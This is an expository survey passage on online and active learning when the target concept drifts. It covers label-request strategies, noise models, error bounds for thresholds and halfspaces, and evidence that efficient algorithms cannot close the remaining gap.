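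T̂_k = log₂(1/√(dΔ)) + 4e·4^k·Δ.

The first term allows for the chance that the sampled examples are unrepresentative. The second allows for outdated labels, and it quadruples from one epoch to the next because there are twice as many labels and the target has had twice as long to move. Hanneke and colleagues adapted the method from an active learner for noisy labels. They use its noise tolerance to handle drift because with drift, as with noise, there may be no rule that fits all the labels.

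### Why each epoch takes about the same number of labels

Ignoring constants and logarithms, after an epoch of n rounds every remaining rule is within about d/n of the target at the start of the batch. The region of disagreement then has probability at most θd/n. The next epoch has 2n rounds, so the learner requests about 2θd labels, whatever n is. Because epochs double in length, a batch of M rounds has log₂ M epochs, and its label count grows only with the logarithm of M.

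For thresholds with Δ = 0.000001, √(d/Δ) is 1,000, and the batch has 1,024 rounds and ten epochs. The table sets all constants to 1 and leaves out the logarithm in the error and the small effect of drift within the batch.

| Rounds of the batch | Distance of remaining rules from the first target | Probability of the region of disagreement | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
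| 5–8 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| 9–16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 17–32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 4 |
| … | … | … | 4 each |
| 513–1,024 | 1/256 | 1/128 | 4 |

The learner requests a total of 35 labels per batch, a label rate of 3.4%, or about 34,000 labels in a million rounds. It makes up to two mistakes per epoch, or about 20 per batch, half of them in the batch's first 32 rounds.

That is about 20,000 mistakes in a million rounds. A learner that requested the same number of labels in bursts would make only about 8,000, because it would keep predicting with a good rule until it started learning again. Hanneke and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to predict with the final rule from the previous batch while learning the next one. By the same rough calculation, the learner then makes four or five mistakes per batch, or about 4,500 in a million rounds. A learner working in bursts would need about 100,000 labels to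 do as well.

The tolerance in the actual algorithm makes the saving smaller. In this example the tolerance is about 10 at first and 12.8 in the last epoch. If the target is at 0.5, even the worst threshold contradicts only about eight of 16 labels, so the learner can't eliminate any rule until the end of the sixth epoch. It therefore requests all the labels in rounds 2 to 64, and about 40 in each of the last four epochs. The total is about 226 labels per batch, a label rate of 22%. With a much slower drift of Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the batch has 131,072 rounds and the learner requests about 800 labels, or 0.6%.

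### The theorem and its proof

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in expectation over T rounds, DriftingActive makes on the order of √(dΔ)·T mistakes and requests on the order of θ√(dΔ)·T labels, both up to a factor of ln(1/(dΔ))·ln(d/Δ). Because the target moves, they take θ to be the largest disagreement coefficient of any rule in the class, with r₀ of order √(dΔ) up to a logarithmic factor.

The proof looks at one batch and compares everything with the target in its first round.

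1. *The first target survives.* In an epoch of n rounds, the target is never more than 2nΔ from where it started, so the first target contradicts at most 2n²Δ of the labels on average. The tolerance is set so that the actual number exceeds it with probability at most √(dΔ). The labels that the learner skipped can't change the comparison, because all remaining rules agree on those examples.
2. *The other survivors are close to it.* A surviving rule contradicts at most T̂ more labels than the best rule, and so at most 2T̂ in total. The first target contradicts at most T̂. The two therefore differ on at most 3T̂ of the n examples. Because the examples are random draws, they also rarely differ on new ones, and their distance is of order d/n up to a logarithm. This step needs the drift part of the tolerance, about nΔ per example, to be no larger than about d/n, which holds as long as n is at most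 about √(d/Δ).
3. *The totals follow from the number of batches.* Each epoch adds about d mistakes and θd labels. The movement of the target within the batch adds at most M²Δ/2 mistakes, which is also of order d. Multiplying by T/M batches gives the theorem, because d/M is about √(dΔ).

Steps 1 and 2 fail with a combined probability of at most 2√(dΔ) per epoch. A failure can cause mistakes throughout the batch, but the batch is short enough that failures add only about d mistakes per epoch on average.

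In the threshold example with Δ = 0.000001, the logarithms multiply to about 190, so even with a constant of 1 the theorem's bounds are 190,000 mistakes and 380,000 labels in a million rounds. At Δ = 10⁻¹⁰ the mistake bound falls from 19% to about 0.5% of rounds.

For intervals, the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving in labels. The class contains arbitrarily short intervals, so the largest θ is 1/r₀ and the label bound is at least T. But the proof only uses θ for the first target of each batch. If that target is always an interval of length around 0.5, θ is 4 and the learner saves labels.

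### Longer and shorter batches

The next table repeats the rough threshold calculation for other batch lengths, now including drift within the batch. The learner predicts with its current rule, as in the original algorithm.

| Rounds per batch | Label rate | Mistake rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 30% | 19% |
| 1,024 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 8,192 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 131,072 | 8.8% | 11% |

If batches are short, the learner spends most of its time relearning. In long batches, the target moves so far that the learner has to tolerate many contradictions, so rules further from the target survive and the region of disagreement stops shrinking. In the last epoch of the longest batch, the learner still requests about 13% of the labels. A smaller tolerance would not help, because the learner could then eliminate the first target and the rules near it.

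The best length in the table is eight times the estimate √(d/Δ). That estimate ignores logarithmic factors, so it leaves out the roughly four labels and two mistakes that a restart takes in each of its ten or more epochs.

### Learning first and then staying silent

A learner that can accept an error ε well above √(dΔ) can instead work in bursts, with about d/ε rounds of learning followed by ε/Δ rounds of silence, and use disagreement-based requests while it learns. The learning phase then takes only about θd labels, apart from a factor for the number of epochs, and the silence makes up most of the cycle. The label rate is therefore about

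θd / (ε/Δ) = θdΔ/ε.

When the learner requests every label in the learning phase, the rate is dΔ/ε². Choosing which labels to request reduces the rate by a factor of 1/(θε), which is large when ε is small and θ is moderate. If θ is close to 1/ε, as it can be for intervals, there is no reduction.

For thresholds with Δ = 0.000001 and ε = 0.01, the learner requests about 23 labels in a learning phase of 128 rounds, then none for 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, it requests about 2,300 labels and makes about 15,000 mistakes. Bursts of full labelling would take about 9,900 labels for the same error. Any learner that guarantees this error needs at least about 100 labels, or Δ/ε per round. Apart from constants and logarithms, the learner's label rate exceeds this lower bound by a factor of θd.

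### Halfspaces and narrower bands

When the targets are halfspaces through the origin and the examples are uniform on the sphere, θ adds a factor of order √d to the label bound. Hanneke and colleagues avoid this factor with a second algorithm, DriftingHalfspaces, which runs in polynomial time and keeps the error at order √(dΔ), up to a logarithmic factor.

In each batch, the learner first requests every label for a number of rounds proportional to d and uses a modified Perceptron to find a weight vector within 1/16 of the target. It then works in stages, each about twice as long as the one before. In each stage it requests a label only if the example lies in a narrow band around the boundary of its current halfspace. At the end of the stage it fits a new weight vector near the old one by minimizing a hinge loss on the labels from the band, then halves the band's width. Throughout the batch,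 it predicts with the final rule from the previous batch.

The band is narrower than the region of disagreement. If the remaining halfspaces are within r of the current one, some of them disagree with it on examples up to about πr from its boundary. On a sphere in many dimensions, most examples lie within a distance of order 1/√d of any given boundary, so a band of width πr has probability of order r√d, which gives the √d in θ. But almost all the examples on which any single halfspace within r disagrees with the current one lie within a distance of order r/√d of the boundary, and a band of that width has probability of only about r. A learner that skips the examples outside this band therefore misses only a small part of those that could rule out each wrong halfspace.

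Each stage uses on the order of d labels, up to logarithmic factors, so a batch uses on the order of d·log²(1/(dΔ)). Since a batch lasts about √(d/Δ) rounds, the expected number of labels in T rounds is of order √(dΔ)·log^(3/2)(1/(dΔ))·T, which does not depend on θ.

### Sudden jumps and changes the learner cannot see

With K sudden jumps of the target, the mistake bound of DriftingHalfspaces becomes √(dΔ)·T + √(d/Δ)·K up to logarithms, so each jump adds about one batch of mistakes. In the worst case, a jump spoils the rest of the current batch, where the learner predicts with an old rule, and the next batch, where it predicts with a rule fitted to a mixture of old and new labels. The earlier bound of Crammer and colleagues adds about d^(1/4)/Δ^(3/4) mistakes per jump. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001 this is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for DriftingHalfspaces, but the earlier bound also covers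 some non-uniform distributions.

The learner can fail to detect a jump in the target. Suppose the threshold learner is a quarter of the way through a batch of 1,024 rounds and has narrowed the threshold to between 0.492 and 0.508 when the target jumps to 0.9. Every label it requests from then on is no. A threshold of 0.508 fits all of these labels, so the learner settles there. It answers yes on every example between 0.508 and 0.9 and doesn't request any of those labels, so by the end of the batch it has made about 300 mistakes without detecting any. It can find the new target only after the restart, which puts every threshold back in the version space.

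The theorem is not affected, because it assumes that the target moves by at most Δ per round. Within a batch of 1,024 rounds, the target moves by at most 0.1%, so changes that the learner doesn't see can add at most that much to its error. In practice, a designer can't rule out jumps. *Active learning with drifting streaming data* warns that learners that request labels only near the decision boundary may miss changes further away, and proposes randomizing some of the requests.

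For thresholds, random requests help most in the version with long silences. If a jump changes 40% of the labels at a random moment in a silence of 10,000 rounds, the learner makes about 2,000 mistakes before it starts learning again. Requesting each label with probability 0.002 during the silence raises the number of labels from 2,300 to 4,300 in a million rounds. If the learner requests a label and finds it was wrong on a point more than 0.02 from its threshold, the target must have jumped, because slow drift can't move it that far. The learner can restart as soon as it finds such a mistake, which happens after about 500 mistakes on average.

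The learner should keep the random labels apart from the others. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) explains that choosing which labels to request can cause a false alarm in a drift detector that monitors errors. It describes a scheme that splits the stream in two and requests labels near the decision boundary in one part and at random in the other. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, describes another common design, in which the learner raises the label rate after a drift alarm, then lowers it below normal for a while to make up for the extra labels.

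### Choosing labels without knowing the drift rate

DriftingActive needs Δ to set both the batch length and the tolerance. If the value used for Δ is too low, the batches are too long and the tolerance is too small, so the learner may eliminate every good rule and keep predicting with a bad one until the next restart.

The adaptive windows of Hanneke and colleagues and of Mazzetto and Upfal don't need Δ, but they need the label of every recent example. No published method seems to choose which labels to request, work without Δ and have comparable guarantees for a drifting target. The window tests compare a rule's errors on old and new labels, which is unreliable if the learner requested the two sets in different regions.

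Running several copies with different guesses also works less well than it does for a learner that sees every label, because each copy needs labels from a different region. In the threshold example, a copy with batches of 1,024 rounds requests 3.4% of the labels, and each doubling of the batch length almost halves that, so running all the copies with batches of 1,024 rounds or more would take about 7.5%. Adding copies with shorter batches, in case the target moves faster, soon brings the total close to 100%. The learner would also need some randomly requested labels to tell which copy is doing best.

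In *Active Online Learning with Hidden Shifting Domains*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2020) adaptively balance errors against labels for a different problem, in which the learner predicts numbers rather than yes or no and the examples come from several hidden domains that may alternate. For linear regression, they prove a tight trade-off between errors and labels that depends on how long each domain lasts and how many dimensions it has.

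### A fixed target with moving examples

In the setting that Yang studied, where the distribution of examples changes but the target doesn't, the method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner needs no tolerance and no restarts, because old labels stay correct. If the distribution is fixed too, the expected number of labels is of order θd·log²T, with about d·log T mistakes.

If the distribution moves within a totally bounded family, the number of labels still grows more slowly than T, provided that θ(r) grows more slowly than 1/r as r shrinks. Yang also gives explicit rates for families in which, for some number m, about ε^(−m) distributions are enough to approximate every member to within ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes for these families is at most of order d^(1/(m+1))·T^(m/(m+1)), and the number of labels is at most θ times that.

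The proof replaces each round's distribution with the nearest of the ε^(−m) representatives. The learner in effect faces ε^(−m) separate problems, each with a fixed distribution and each adding about d mistakes. The approximation adds at most ε mistakes per round, or εT in total. Balancing dε^(−m) against εT gives ε = (d/T)^(1/(m+1)).

For example, suppose the examples are uniform on an interval of length 0.2 whose position can change every round. About 1/ε positions are enough, so m = 1. For thresholds and a million rounds, ε is 0.001 and the two terms are about 1,000 each, so the mistake bound is about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound grows as √T. If the target moves, the mistakes and labels of DriftingActive grow in proportion to T.

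Yang also proves lower bounds for linear separators and most other geometric classes. For some family of distributions, every learner makes at least on the order of T^(m/(m+1)) mistakes, and any learner that keeps its mistakes to that order must also request at least on the order of T^(m/(m+1)) labels.

If the examples aren't drawn from any distribution, the region of disagreement has no fixed probability, so θ is of no use. *Selective Sampling with Drift* (2014) treats this case for linear classifiers. Its learner uses randomization to decide whether to request each label, and the analysis counts all mistakes, including those in rounds where the learner doesn't see the label. Like the Perceptron analyses, it compares the number of mistakes with the total hinge loss of a sequence of weight vectors that may change over time.

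### How many mistakes a label prevents

The bounds so far describe particular algorithms, but a learner can always request fewer labels and accept more mistakes. *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (2021) studies the best possible trade-off between labels and mistakes, as a function of T, when examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It examines general classes of finite VC dimension and several constructed examples, and remarks that theorists know much less about this problem than about active learning from a fixed pool of examples.

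For a fixed threshold, halving the number of labels multiplies the mistake bound by about 70. The learner that requests a label whenever the remaining rules disagree needs about 28 labels in a million rounds and makes at most about 28 mistakes. If it stops requesting labels after the first 1,000 rounds, it needs only about 14. However, the remaining gap has an expected length of up to 0.002, so the learner may make up to 2,000 mistakes in the later rounds. For the two constant rules with a target that switches, halving the number of labels only doubles the number of mistakes.

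## Label noise and computing time

The √(dΔ) rate for random examples assumes that every label is correct and that the learner has unlimited time to search the class for the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. The best possible rate depends on the type of label noise when labels can be wrong, and on the class when computing time is limited. Most results for limited computing time concern halfspaces.

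### Labels that can be wrong in any way

If any label may be wrong, the learner can only be expected to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. Its excess error in a round is its error minus that rule's error. The drift rate Δ now applies to the joint distribution of example and label.

A learner needs more labels when they are noisy. Suppose 52% of labels are yes, whatever the example, and the class contains only two rules, always yes and always no. Always yes is the better rule, with an error of 48% instead of 52%. The share of yes labels in a sample of n has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which falls to 2 percentage points, the margin over 50%, only at n = 625. In general, finding a rule within ε of the best takes on the order of d/ε² labels, compared with d/ε when all labels are correct. A window of m labels therefore has an estimation error of about √(d/m) instead of d/m.

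Balancing this against the drift term mΔ gives a window of d^(1/3)/Δ^(2/3) labels and an excess error of (dΔ)^(1/3). With d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the window is about 4,600 labels and the excess error is about 4.6%, compared with 1,000 labels and 1% without noise. Halving the error now requires the target to drift eight times as slowly, rather than four times.

Helmbold and Long had already remarked that a learner can keep its excess error below ε if Δ is at most of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)). *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* proves that the same condition suffices for drifting joint distributions, and that Δ cannot exceed the order of ε³/d. Mazzetto and Upfal credit Long with removing the logarithm, which makes (dΔ)^(1/3) the exact order of the smallest achievable excess error.

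An example shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose there are ten equally likely points and a class that can label them in every possible way, so d = 10. At first every label is a fair coin toss. The adversary then secretly picks a favoured label for each point and raises its probability by Δ per round. After 4,600 rounds, the favoured label has a probability of 54.6%, and each point has come up about 460 times. The favoured label's share of those 460 labels averages 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a majority vote picks the wrong label about one time in six. Each wrong choice adds about 9 percentage points to the error on that point, so the excess error is about 1.5%. Giving recent labels more weight helps only a little.

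After t rounds, the bias is tΔ. Detecting it takes about 1/(tΔ)² labels per point, and the learner has t/d labels per point. The two numbers are equal when t³ = d/Δ², and the bias is then (dΔ)^(1/3).

The same exponent appears in the model of Crammer and colleagues, where an adversary picks a new distribution in every round, but the probability that two near rules disagree never exceeds λ. For N rules and arbitrary labels, their batch method has an excess error of order (λ ln N)^(1/3). Without constants, this is about 19% for 1,024 thresholds and λ = 0.001, compared with 8% when the labels are correct.

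### Noise that stays below one half

In the construction with ten points, the labels are almost coin tosses. Two standard noise models exclude this. In random classification noise, every label is wrong with the same probability η < 1/2. In Massart noise, the probability may vary between examples in a way the learner doesn't know, but it never exceeds η. A spam filter user who hits the wrong button 5% of the time produces random classification noise. If the user instead mislabels 30% of newsletters and 5% of other emails, the result is Massart noise with η = 0.3.

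Ma and colleagues proved in June 2026 that the √(dΔ) rate still holds under both kinds of noise if computing time is unlimited. Their method divides the rounds into batches and, in each batch, uses the rule that fit the previous batch's labels with the fewest errors. Its excess error is of order √(dΔ/(1 − 2η)), up to logarithmic factors.

The proof uses the fact that examples on which two rules agree don't affect the comparison between them. Suppose a rule disagrees with the target on a fraction v of examples. The target is right on each of these with probability at least 1 − η, so the rule's excess error e is at least (1 − 2η)v. In a window of m labels, chance affects the comparison only on the roughly vm examples where the two disagree, so the random error is about √(dv/m) instead of √(d/m). The rule can therefore look better than the target only if e is at most about √(dv/m). Since v is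 at most e/(1 − 2η), e is then at most about d/((1 − 2η)m). Balancing this bound against mΔ gives the rate.

The table uses d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001 and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Noise | Window | Excess error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| η = 0.1 | 1,100 | 1.1% |
| η = 1/3 | 1,700 | 1.7% |
| η = 0.45 | 3,200 | 3.2% |
| Arbitrary | 4,600 | 4.6% |

Random label noise also reduces how much the joint distribution changes when the target moves. If a random third of the labels are wrong and the target moves so that it disagrees with its old position on a fraction p of examples, the joint distribution changes by only p/3. The same Δ therefore allows the target to move three times as fast as it could without noise.

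Ma and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for halfspaces with random classification noise. The argument resembles the one with the water trucks, except that the observer now needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² observations behind a truck, instead of one, to tell whether it is spraying. The bound holds when (1 − 2η)³ > dΔ, which in the example means η below about 0.477. When η is closer to 1/2, the bound for arbitrary noise is the smaller of the two.

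### Efficient algorithms for correct labels

All these results require finding the rule that contradicts the fewest labels, and no efficient method does this for halfspaces in general. If some halfspace contradicts no label, finding one is much easier, because each label is a linear inequality in the weights and linear programming solves such a system in polynomial time.

The learner can use this if its window is short enough that it probably contains no outdated labels. With Δ = 0.00001, a window of m = 1/√Δ ≈ 316 rounds contains at most 0.5 outdated labels on average and has at least about a 60% chance of containing none. The estimation error d/m is then d√Δ, or 3.2% for d = 10.

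Helmbold and Long reach the same rate, up to a logarithm, with an algorithm that tolerates a few outdated labels. It draws random subsamples of the window, looks for a rule that fits each subsample perfectly, and keeps the rule that contradicts the fewest labels in the whole window. For example, if five of 1,000 labels are outdated and d = 10, each subsample has 645 labels, drawn with replacement. About 4% of such subsamples contain none of the five outdated labels, so 100 attempts almost always include at least one. Because the number of outdated labels is unknown, the algorithm repeats the procedure for each possible number.

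A rule that fits a clean subsample can still contradict other labels. Helmbold and Long prove that, with high probability, the final rule contradicts at most 7d + 1 times as many labels as the best rule. This factor raises the error from √(dΔ) to d√Δ. The method works for any class with an efficient way to find a consistent rule, such as rectangular boxes. For boxes, removing the factor's dependence on d would give a better approximation algorithm for set cover, the problem of covering a set with as few of the given subsets as possible.

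This approach fails when labels are noisy. If 10% of labels are wrong, only about one in 38,000 random subsamples of 100 examples has every label correct.

### The Modified Perceptron

Crammer and colleagues analysed a simpler algorithm, the Modified Perceptron, which Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala had designed for a fixed target. It changes its weight vector w only after a mistake, when it replaces w with w − 2(w·x)x. If w and x have length 1, the new vector also has length 1, and its dot product with x has the same size but the opposite sign. With correct labels, an update never increases the angle between w and the target.

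Here two halfspaces count as near if the angle between them is below a fixed limit. If that limit is a constant fraction of λ, the mistake rate is of order (λd)^(1/4).

1. Let p be the probability of a mistake. Because near halfspaces rarely disagree, the examples can't crowd around the boundary, so about half the mistakes fall at least about p/√d from both the learner's boundary and the target's.
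2. Each of these mistakes reduces the angle between w and the target by a fraction of about p²/d. The angle is at least about p, so the reduction is at least about p³/d.
3. Mistakes happen with probability p, so the angle falls by about p⁴/d per round on average, while the target's movement adds about λ. The two balance when p is about (λd)^(1/4).

For a fixed uniform distribution on the sphere, this gives (dΔ)^(1/4). Crammer and colleagues didn't know whether an efficient algorithm could reach √(λd). Hanneke and colleagues answered this question for the uniform distribution with the DriftingHalfspaces algorithm.

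DriftingHalfspaces is efficient because it minimizes a convex hinge loss instead of searching for the halfspace that contradicts the fewest labels. The loss becomes steeper as the band around the boundary narrows, and the stages end before outdated labels make up too much of the band. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, a batch has about 1,000 rounds, so up to about 1% of labels are outdated by its end, and these lie close to the boundary. Once the band contains only about 1% of examples, outdated labels make up a large part of it.

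The table compares the error rates for correct labels and Δ = 0.00001, without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Examples | Error rate | d = 10 | d = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest contradictions (not efficient) | Any fixed distribution | √(dΔ) | 1% | 3.2% |
| Helmbold and Long | Any fixed distribution | d√Δ | 3.2% | 32% |
| Modified Perceptron | Uniform on the sphere, and some others | (dΔ)^(1/4) | 10% | 18% |
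| DriftingHalfspaces | Uniform on the sphere | √(dΔ) | 1% | 3.2% |

Helmbold and Long's rate is better than the Modified Perceptron's in low dimensions, up to about d = 46 here.

### What the simulations showed

Crammer and colleagues also included the Modified Perceptron in their simulations with 5,000 artificial examples. They drew the examples from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, mapped them into 1,000 dimensions, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The target's weight vector moved either by a random step in each round or by the same step every time.

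With d = 5 and random steps, the Modified Perceptron made about 4% fewer mistakes than the ordinary one. With d = 50 and constant steps, it made 15% fewer. In both cases it did worse for about the first 500 examples. Its advantage disappeared at about d = 15 for random steps and d = 150 for constant steps, and the ordinary Perceptron did better at larger d. Crammer and colleagues could not explain this.

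The theory explains little of these results. The ordinary Perceptron was hard to beat, although it has no comparable guarantee on these data because Gaussian examples can fall arbitrarily close to the boundary. The bound for the Modified Perceptron is the same for both kinds of movement, but the break-even points differ by a factor of ten. The bound also grows with the dimension of the space, whereas in the experiments the underlying dimension d mattered much more than the 1,000 dimensions of the data.

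In low dimensions, random steps were also slightly harder to follow than constant ones. With d = 20, most algorithms made about 550 mistakes with random steps and 400 with constant ones. For a rotating half-plane, by contrast, random movement is easier. The results probably differ because repeating the same step keeps lengthening the weight vector in one direction, so its angle changes less and less and the target almost stops moving.

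### Noisy labels in polynomial time

In 2026, Ma and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for drifting halfspaces with a guarantee under noisy labels, specifically Massart noise. It assumes a margin γ, meaning that when all examples and target weight vectors have length 1, the target's score on every example is at least γ in absolute value. The algorithm takes η, γ and Δ as inputs and works in batches, called epochs, of about Δ^(−2/3) rounds times a logarithmic factor.

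1. Throughout a batch, it predicts with the halfspace it chose at the end of the previous batch.
2. At the end of the batch, it goes through the first half of the labelled examples once, changes a weight vector w after each one, and keeps all the intermediate vectors.
3. It counts how many labels in the second half each of these vectors contradicts, and chooses the one with the fewest.

After an example x with label y, written as +1 or −1, the update adds

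μ·c·y·x / max(|w·x|, γ)

to w, where μ is a small step size and c is 2(1 − η) if w misclassified the example and 2η if it was right. If the result is longer than 1, the algorithm scales it down to length 1.

The two values of c cancel out the noise on average. Take η = 0.2, so that c is 1.6 or 0.4, and suppose that exactly 20% of labels are wrong. If w agrees with the target on x, 80% of labels push w towards the target's answer with weight 0.4, and 20% push it away with weight 1.6. Since 0.8 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 1.6 are both 0.32, w does not move on average. If w disagrees with the target, 80% of labels push it towards the target's answer with weight 1.6 and 20% push it away with weight 0.4, which gives a net push of 1.2 towards the target's answer.

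Dividing by |w·x| makes mistakes close to the boundary count as much as those far from it. Without this weighting, w could make many mistakes on examples with small scores and hardly move. Dividing by γ instead when |w·x| is smaller than γ keeps any single step from becoming too long.

The proof follows the squared distance between w and a fixed reference vector, much as for the Perceptron. Over m examples, the average error exceeds η by at most about 1/(γ√m) plus a drift term. Because the targets' weight vectors can be far apart, Ma and colleagues use the target at the end of the first half as the reference and bound the probability that earlier targets disagree with it. This probability is of order mΔ for a fixed η, and each such example adds at most about 1/γ, so the drift term is mΔ/γ. Balancing the two terms gives m = Δ^(−2/3) and an error of

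η + Δ^(1/3)/γ,

up to logarithms, with probability at least 9/10 in each round after the first batch. The proof shows only that at least one intermediate vector is this good, and the algorithm needs the second half of the batch to find it.

For Δ = 0.00001, Δ^(1/3) is about 2.2%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the second term is therefore about 4.3% for a margin of 0.5 and about 22% for a margin of 0.1.

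The benchmark is also weaker than before, because it is η instead of the error of the best halfspace. If 30% of newsletters have the wrong label but only 5% of other mail does, the best halfspace may have an error below 10%, while the guaranteed error bound is never below 30%. Ma and colleagues point out that beating η by more than a vanishing amount is computationally hard under Massart noise, even if nothing drifts.

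With random classification noise, the best halfspace's error equals the noise rate, and the algorithm can get close to that error without knowing the rate. The noise rate changes by at most Δ per round, so it is nearly constant within a batch. The algorithm runs the procedure for each of about Δ^(−1/3) possible noise rates, or 46 in the example, and keeps the best result. Its error exceeds that of the best halfspace by at most the order of Δ^(1/3)/γ, up to logarithmic factors.

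The same approach also improves on earlier results for correct labels. Those results use a window of 1/√Δ rounds, in which one halfspace probably fits every label, and give an error of order √Δ/γ² when there is a margin γ. Ma and colleagues use longer batches of m ≈ 1/√(γΔ) rounds and an unweighted update that is essentially the Perceptron's. The estimation error is then about 1/(γ²m) and the drift term is about mΔ/γ, so the total error is about √Δ/γ^(3/2). With Δ = 0.00001 and γ = 0.1, the error falls from 32% to 10%. A learner with unlimited computing time could reach about √Δ/γ, or 3.2%.

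### Evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better

With random label noise, the error of the efficient algorithm grows as Δ^(1/3), although Δ^(1/2) is possible with unlimited computing time. Ma and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid this gap, based on a problem of telling two situations apart.

In both situations, the examples are random vectors of d entries, each +1 or −1, with d of order 1/γ. In the first, the target always answers yes, and each label is wrong with probability 1/3, whatever the example. The second is the same until the last m = γ^(−1/6)Δ^(−2/3) rounds, when the target starts to answer no on a slowly growing set of examples that lie far out in a secret direction. As this set grows, the noise rate falls just enough to keep the overall share of no labels at exactly 1/3. When the target answers no on 5% of examples, for instance, the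 noise rate is 31.5%.

So neither the examples nor the share of no labels reveals the change. An algorithm given the secret direction would detect the change easily, because about two thirds of the labels in the growing set are no, instead of one third. But there are exponentially many possible directions, and any two are nearly perpendicular. A learner with an excess error well below Δ^(1/3)γ^(−1/6) would solve the problem, because its hypothesis would predict no on a noticeable share of examples only if the target had moved.

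Ma and colleagues prove that low-degree polynomial tests can't distinguish the two situations. Such a test computes a polynomial of all the examples and labels, with few factors in each term, and compares the result with a threshold. Averages and correlations are simple examples of such polynomials. For any degree up to a small power of 1/γ, the polynomial's average values in the two situations differ by less than one standard deviation.

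The possible directions are nearly perpendicular, so the signal mostly cancels out when the proof averages over them. A round in which the target is negative on a fraction jΔ of examples adds only about (jΔ)²/√d to the detectable signal. Over m rounds, these contributions add up to about m³Δ²/√d, which stays small until m reaches about d^(1/6)Δ^(−2/3). The rate for arbitrary noise also came from the cube of the number of rounds.

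This is evidence against only a family of algorithms. To extend it to all polynomial-time algorithms, Ma and colleagues rely on the low-degree conjecture, which states roughly that if polynomials of degree slightly above log n can't solve a natural statistical testing problem of size n, no polynomial-time algorithm can. An unconditional proof would be very hard to find because it would also show that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, a learner could find the halfspace with the fewest contradictions in polynomial time and reach the faster rate.

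The upper and lower bounds have the same power of Δ but different powers of γ. The lower bound applies only to small margins, below about 0.0036 when Δ = 0.00001. When Δ = 10⁻¹² and γ = 0.0005, ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner with unlimited computing time has an excess error of about 0.0045% on the hard instance. The lower bound for efficient learners is about 0.035%, while the new algorithm guarantees only that excess error is at most 20%. An efficient algorithm with a guarantee hundreds of times better would not contradict the lower bound.

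Ma and colleagues also ask what is possible when the examples have a well-behaved distribution, such as a log-concave one, and the labels may be wrong in any way. Efficient algorithms exist for this case when nothing drifts, but the question is open for a drifting target.
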